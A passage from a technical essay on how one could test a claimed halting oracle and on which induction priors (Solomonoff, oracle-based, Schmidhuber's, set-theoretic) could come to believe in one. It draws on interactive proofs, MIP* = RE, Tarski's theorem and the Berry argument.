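Taylor gives a different proof in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*. If a machine halts with every arbitration oracle, a program can confirm this by a finite search. If some fixed procedure could turn any arbitration oracle into a halting oracle, the same search would confirm every case in which a machine with a halting oracle halts, but Taylor shows that no program can do that.

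Adleman and Blum showed that only a high oracle lets a learner identify every computable sequence in the limit. No low oracle is high, so a low oracle in a box could pass every test for an arbitration oracle and still not enable Gold's learner to identify all of these sequences.

### Asking the box for proof

The box might also supply evidence along with its answers. Leitsch and colleagues prove that this evidence cannot always be a short proof. If a program halts, a record of its run proves that it does. Suppose that a computable function g(n) bounded the length of the shortest such proof for every halting program of n bits. One could then decide whether a program halts by checking all proofs of up to g(n) symbols, since a program with no proof of halting among them would run forever. The halting problem is undecidable, so no such g exists. Even a limit of 10^(10ⁿ) symbols is too low for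 infinitely many programs. The situation is worse for programs that run forever, because any proof system that a program can check either misses some of them or wrongly proves that some halting program runs forever.

A tester can sometimes check a box's answer by questioning the box instead of reading a long proof. In an example from Leitsch and colleagues, a box reports that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The tester secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the box which one it was. A powerful box can always answer correctly if the networks are different. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

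Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such conversations let a fast tester check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This goes well beyond what most computer scientists expect short proofs to cover. Shamir's result counts against an earlier conjecture by Svozil that testers could not verify an oracle for problems harder than the NP-complete ones, which are the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

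But no such conversation with a single box can settle every halting question. Suppose there were a randomised check that always came to an end, whatever the box replied. If a program runs forever, a suitable box convinces the tester of this with probability at least 2/3. If the program halts, no box convinces the tester with probability above 1/3. A Turing machine could then solve the halting problem without a box:

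1. For the given program, write out every possible conversation, including every coin toss by the tester and every reply by the box. If the box replies in bits and every conversation ends, there are only finitely many of them, again by König's lemma.
2. List every strategy that a box could follow. A strategy is a rule that picks each reply from the messages the box has received so far, so it cannot depend on coin tosses that the tester keeps secret. There are only finitely many strategies. For each one, go through all the tester's coin tosses and calculate the chance that the tester ends up convinced.
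3. The highest of these chances is the best that any box can achieve. If it is at least 2/3, the program runs forever. If it is at most 1/3, the program halts.

No such check exists, because no Turing machine can solve the halting problem. The same calculation rules out such a check for "halts" answers.

### Two boxes that share entanglement

The calculation fails if the tester questions two boxes that share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate. There are still finitely many conversations, but the boxes can base their replies on entangled states of any size, and no program can calculate the best chance of success over all such states.

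*MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) proved that a fast tester can use two such boxes to confirm that a program halts. The tester constructs a game from the program, sends each box a random question, and checks the two replies against each other. If the program halts, boxes with the right strategy win with certainty. If it runs forever, no pair of boxes wins with probability above one half. The tester's work depends on the program's length and not on its running time, so a few rounds could confirm the halting of a program that runs for longer than the age of the universe. The title states that MIP\*, the class of problems that a tester can check with entangled boxes, equals RE, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a program can confirm.

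The proof depends on *compressing* games. *MIPco=coRE* explains how the tester can hand over most of its work to the boxes, which draw their own questions by measuring their shared particles and reply in a form that the tester can spot-check. A chain of games then encodes the program. In game n, the tester runs the program for n steps. If it halts, the boxes win. Otherwise, they play the compressed version of game n + 1. If the program halts after 1,000 steps, the boxes win game 1,000 automatically. Compression preserves a guaranteed win, so they can also win game 999, game 998 and so on down to game 1. If the program never halts, the chain never reaches an automatic win. In the original proof, each compression increases the entanglement that the boxes need to win more than half the time, so no finite amount is enough.

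*Two prover perfect zero knowledge for MIP\** (2024) shows that the tester and boxes can do this in a single round without the tester learning anything except that the program halts.

This helps someone test a supposed halting oracle. If a single box wrongly reports that a program halts, the tester can run the program forever without confirming the error. Two isolated boxes that make the same false claim lose the game at least half the time, so repeated play exposes them with probability one, while a genuine pair never loses. The tester can expose a false "runs forever" by running the program until it halts. A computable tester can therefore refute a false claim that the boxes are always right with probability one. This does not contradict the theorem about complete hypotheses, which requires success on every sequence of observations, including those that only communicating boxes could produce.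 Here the tester must assume that the boxes are isolated and that their entanglement follows the usual rules.

The tester cannot use the game to confirm that a program runs forever. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) explains that every problem in MIP\* is in RE. A program can try ever larger entangled states until it finds a strategy that wins more than half the time, if there is one. If entangled boxes could also certify that programs run forever, one could run this search for the claim that a program halts and the claim that it runs forever at the same time. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would decide the halting problem.

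Winning the game does not prove that the boxes hypercompute either, because for any one program that halts, an ordinary quantum computer of finite but possibly enormous size could supply the winning strategy.

*MIPco=coRE* proves that two boxes can certify non-halting, but the result depends on a more general mathematical model of entanglement than the usual one. In the usual model, each box has its own quantum system. In the more general model, both boxes act on a single system, and the order of their measurements must not affect the results. The two models differ only for infinite systems, and nobody knows whether the difference occurs in nature. One known game could in theory distinguish them, but its question and answer sets have about 10²⁰ elements, far too many for an experiment. *MIPco=coRE* also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a game distinguishes the two models.

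### An ideal Bayesian that allows for oracles

A Bayesian agent whose prior gives a halting oracle some positive weight can reach the right conclusion about every box, genuine or fake, which no computable tester can do. Suppose the agent faces a single box and gives the rest of its prior weight to the universal predictor M. If the box keeps answering correctly, M's probability for the whole list of answers goes to zero as the list grows, so the agent's probability for the oracle goes to 1. If the box ever gives a wrong answer, the agent's probability for the oracle drops to zero immediately, because the oracle hypothesis gave that answer no chance.

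The oracle hypothesis may take a very long time to become more probable than M's alternatives. If it starts with a weight of 2^(−100), then, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, it becomes about a million times more probable than they are once the box has covered all programs of up to 120 bits, which requires about 3 × 10³⁶ answers.

Besides time, the agent needs to know what probability each hypothesis assigns to the box's answer before it can update on that answer. The oracle hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the correct answer, so the agent can update correctly only if it already knows whether the program halts. In effect, it compares the box's answers with those of its own halting oracle.

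No computable prior could replace that oracle. A machine with a fair coin can generate data according to any computable prior, and by the theorem on coin-tossing machines, it prints the full sequence of halting answers with probability zero. Every computable prior therefore assigns probability zero to the true halting oracle.

If a computable agent tries to imitate the ideal Bayesian's probabilities without following Bayes's rule, its probabilities will still fail to converge to the right answer for at least one box, genuine or fake. If they always converged to the right answer, reading any probability above one half as "true" would give a computable method for deciding in the limit whether a box is a halting oracle, and no such method exists.

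## Priors built on stronger machines

An agent that assigns positive prior weight to the existence of a halting oracle can come to believe that one exists. A more systematic fix would give the agent a whole class of hypotheses that use such an oracle.

### A universal prior with a halting oracle

If every machine in Solomonoff's construction has access to a halting oracle, the new universal prior, M₁, is a weighted average of all semimeasures that these machines can approximate from below. Dominance holds as before, so M₁'s total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the enlarged class by at most a constant.

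A short program with the oracle can print the answers for all ordinary programs in order. If that program is 200 bits long, M₁ gives the infinite list a probability of at least about 2^(−200) and loses at most about 200 bits on it, however long the box runs. Solomonoff's M loses about L bits on the answers for programs of up to L bits, so its loss grows without limit. M₁ also has a finite total loss on the digits of Omega and on the sequence that Hutter and Muchnik constructed to make M fail.

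Enlarging the prior without stronger machines does not have this effect. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages the Solomonoff priors of different universal machines and finds that an average over all of them is another Solomonoff prior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the machine a string of bits as an oracle. If the string contains only zeros after some point, one can build it into an ordinary universal machine. An oracle extends the class only if no program can generate its answers.

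Taylor remarked that a prior over oracle machines probably favours a true halting oracle over an arbitration oracle that imitates one, but only by a constant factor. If the imitation takes 50 more bits to describe, the true oracle starts out about 2^50 times as probable, and tests that both pass leave this ratio unchanged.

M₁ is also harder to compute than M. A program with a halting oracle can approximate M₁'s values from below, but calculating M₁'s predictions requires an oracle for the halting problem of machines that have a halting oracle. This is an instance of Kusum's point about deterministic oracles.

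M₁ gives probability zero to a box that solves this harder halting problem, and a prior based on such a box would give probability zero to a box that solves the halting problem one level up. As *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) notes, the machines at each level have their own busy beaver function, which they cannot compute. Averaging the universal priors of all finite levels would cover every sequence definable in arithmetic. But the average would still give probability zero to a box that marks every sentence of arithmetic true or false, because each prior in it does.

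### The diagonal proofs at every level

Sterkenburg argues that the arithmetical hierarchy has no level at which the universal predictor belongs to the class it covers, because two diagonal proofs apply again at every level.

Putnam's proof covers predictors that a machine can compute. If the machine has a halting oracle, the same construction defeats every predictor computable with that oracle, including every limit computable predictor and therefore M.

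Sterkenburg's other proof deals with predictors whose probabilities a machine can only approximate from below. Suppose that such a predictor converged to the correct bits on every computable sequence. A program could then do the following:

1. Start with the empty string.
2. Consider the current string followed by no 1s, by one 1, by two 1s and so on. For each of these, approximate from below the probability that the predictor gives to another 1, running all the approximations in parallel.
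3. As soon as one of the probabilities exceeds 0.5, append that number of 1s and then a 0.
4. Return to step 2 with the longer string.

The search in step 2 always succeeds. The current string followed by endless 1s is a computable sequence, so the predictor must eventually give the next 1 a probability above 0.5. So the program generates an infinite sequence with infinitely many 0s, and the predictor gives each of those 0s a probability below 0.5. This contradicts the assumption that the predictor converges on every computable sequence.

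For machines with a halting oracle, the proof rules out predictors that those machines can approximate from below. Solomonoff's construction does not avoid the problem, even though M belongs to its own class of semimeasures, because M's predictions do not have the same kind of computability as its values.

Sterkenburg also asks why anyone who accepts an uncomputable predictor should stop at Solomonoff's class. A plain average over all computable measures would learn the same computable laws, and an average over all limit computable measures would learn more. Reflective oracles avoid the diagonal proofs by answering some questions at random. But a class built on a limit computable reflective oracle leaves out the true answers to the halting problem.

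### Machines that revise their output

Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), considered universes that a program can describe only if it may revise its output. In one example, simple laws govern everything except some apparent noise, and the nth bit of the noise is 1 if the nth program halts. No program can print this universe's history without revising its output. But a program can start with 0 for every noise bit, change a bit to 1 when the corresponding program halts, and recalculate the rest of the history, and each part of the history will eventually stop changing.

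Solomonoff's machines never erase output. Schmidhuber's *general* machines may make any change to their output, and his *enumerable output machines* may change it only to something later in alphabetical order. They may replace a 0 with a 1, for example, whatever bits come after it. A universal enumerable output machine that reads coin tosses as its program defines a new prior, μ<sup>E</sup>. Short programs make this machine's output converge to the answers to the halting problem and to the digits of Omega, so μ<sup>E</sup> gives both infinite sequences a positive probability.

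μ<sup>E</sup> is limit computable, so its predictions need no stronger oracle than M's do. In *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber therefore recommended it over Solomonoff's prior for anyone who accepts limit computable priors. An agent that used it could come to expect correct answers from a halting box forever, at no extra cost in the arithmetical hierarchy.

This success depends on how the box writes its answers. If it prints 1 for "runs forever" and 0 for "halts", a machine would have to start with 1s and change some of them to 0s, which moves the output backwards in alphabetical order. μ<sup>E</sup> gives this sequence probability zero. To see why, suppose that its probability were positive:

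1. Pick a number r that is larger than the total probability of everything after the sequence, but smaller than that total plus the probability of the sequence itself.
2. For any finite string, a program can approximate from below the total probability of everything from that string onward. This total exceeds r if the string comes before the sequence, but not if it comes after.
3. The program can therefore confirm which strings come before the sequence, and so approach the sequence from below.
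4. Another program can approach it from above, by starting with all 1s and changing a 1 to a 0 whenever a program halts. Together, the two approximations would make the sequence computable, which it is not.

For the same reason, μ<sup>E</sup> gives Omega a positive probability but gives probability zero to Omega with its 0s and 1s swapped. Averaging μ<sup>E</sup> with its mirror image would cover both, but no limit computable prior dominates all the others. The proof, which Schmidhuber credits to Hutter, starts with any limit computable prior P that gives every finite string a positive probability. The strings are divided into blocks, with at least 2n strings in the nth block. In each block, a new prior Q gives n times P's probability to a string with the lowest probability under P. Q's total for the block is no more than P's. Q is also limit computable, given a rule that prevents small changes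 in the approximations of P from switching the choice of string. But on the chosen strings, Q exceeds P by factors that grow without limit, so P does not dominate Q.

This argument does not work against M within M's own class, because a semimeasure in that class can only raise its estimates. If it had assigned probability to a string that turned out not to have the lowest value, it could not lower that probability.

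Feeding coin tosses to a universal general machine would define a still broader prior. Schmidhuber did not adopt it because it is not limit computable. Some general programs keep changing their output forever, and no limit computable procedure can identify all of them. Schmidhuber suggested that someone who believes that what nobody can describe does not exist may discard such priors.

This reason is weak because it depends on counting only procedures as descriptions. The broader prior, like M₁, has a short, exact definition. Schmidhuber conceded that patterns such as the halting noise might be impossible to detect, and eventually favoured a narrower prior under which universes that take longer to compute are less probable.

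### A prior over descriptions in set theory

Dai proposed skipping the hierarchy of machines and measuring an object's complexity by the length of a description of it in the language of set theory. If the language has n symbols, each description of length l adds n^(−l) to the probability of the object it describes. The descriptions must be encoded so that none is the beginning of another, or the total would be infinite. This prior gives positive probability to a halting oracle, the stronger oracles of the arithmetical hierarchy and the box that decides all of arithmetic, because they all have short definitions in set theory.

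Dai later noticed that this prior gives probability zero to a device that decides every statement of set theory, whereas people would give the device a small chance of being genuine. The probability is zero because of Tarski's theorem. Suppose that some formula True(s) of the language held for exactly the true sentences. A standard construction would then give a sentence G equivalent to "G is not True", so G would be true exactly if it were not true. The formula therefore cannot exist, and the language cannot describe the device's complete output. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* makes the same argument about priors based on second-order logic, a more expressive language.

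One participant in the discussion of that list replied that the device is inconceivable rather than improbable. If it could answer every question about the universe that contains it, one could ask whether it will answer "no" to that very question, and neither answer would be correct. But Dai's device decides only the statements of one logic, and describing the universe that contains it requires a richer language, so no contradiction follows.

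Another suggestion replaced truth with truth in every model that is a set, which the language can express. This may describe a different device. If only the universe of all sets is large enough to satisfy the axioms of set theory, the sentence "the axioms of set theory are false" is false but holds in every model that is a set. The substitute device would then print "true", while Dai's would print "false". Participants disagreed about whether any set is large enough to satisfy the axioms.

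Even for objects it covers, the prior may depend on facts that nobody can settle. One participant asked how the prior would handle the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The usual axioms neither prove nor refute this hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. The reply was that the description should count toward whichever number is correct, even if nobody knows which one it is. People already have to act under this kind of uncertainty, for example when deciding whether to look for a fast algorithm that may not exist.

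Dai wanted a method of induction that would give a truth device for *any* formal language a positive probability, or a principled reason for giving it none. Tarski's theorem makes this difficult because no language in a given set contains the truth predicate for the whole set. The theorem counts against every fixed formal prior, but it does not show that people have a better one. A person who meets the device can adopt a richer language to describe it without already having a prior over all such languages.

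### The Berry argument

Dai's other general argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twenty words". That phrase seems to define the number in fewer than twenty words. Dai used an almost unimaginably small probability, but 2^(−10,000) is small enough:

1. Let P be any prior over finite strings that has an exact definition, and suppose that the definition takes 1,000 bits.
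2. Since probabilities sum to at most 1, no more than 2^10,000 strings can have a probability of 2^(−10,000) or higher. Let x be the first string with a lower probability, going through the strings in order of length. It has at most 10,000 bits, so it would fit on a page.
3. "The first string to which P gives a probability below 2^(−10,000)", together with the definition of P, describes x in perhaps 1,100 bits.
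4. A prior that favours everything with a short description should therefore give x a probability of roughly 2^(−1,100) or more.
5. P gives x less than 2^(−10,000), so P is not such a prior.

If the definition of P is much longer, one can choose a smaller probability in step 2. Demski asked whether the argument requires probability to depend only on description length. Dai answered with a version that uses only dominance. He picks a series of strings that are extremely improbable under P and defines a new prior that gives them much higher probabilities, as in Hutter's proof. The new prior is definable at most one level above P in Tarski's hierarchy of languages, and P does not dominate it.

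Demski first suspected that x was ill-defined because its definition seemed to refer to every level of that hierarchy. Dai pointed out that x is well-defined for any particular well-defined P, which is enough to refute each candidate P.

Several commenters on Dai's 2012 list thought that P might be right about x. They argued that a description nobody can use to compute x gives no reason to expect x to turn up. Dai asked how anyone could rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device to find and print x. This reply is strong when P is a computable prior or Solomonoff's. To defend P's figure, someone would have to give such a device a probability of less than about 2^(−10,000), and even Davis, who doubted that hypercomputation was possible, accepted that the universe might be hypercomputational. The reply is less persuasive for priors that already include powerful oracles,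 because there are fewer physically plausible candidates for a device that could find x.

Another commenter proposed redefining "computable" to include the output of such a device if one ever appeared. People might well do this, but they would be replacing the prior, which Bayes's rule does not allow.

Recent writing mostly avoids these arguments. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, from November 2025, assumes that the world is computed. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) doubts that a formal prior is a useful way to define probability and prefers to ask which bet or action is at stake. Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, still includes Solomonoff induction among the ideas with problems.

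Yudkowsky replied that a prior need only match the reasoning available to us, which is computable. Demski objected that this does not single out Solomonoff's prior, because other priors dominate it. An agent could partly approximate even Schmidhuber's broadest prior by using a theorem prover to find programs whose output provably settles. But Demski later conceded that any prior an agent approximates this way cannot strictly dominate Solomonoff's, because the approximation is computable.
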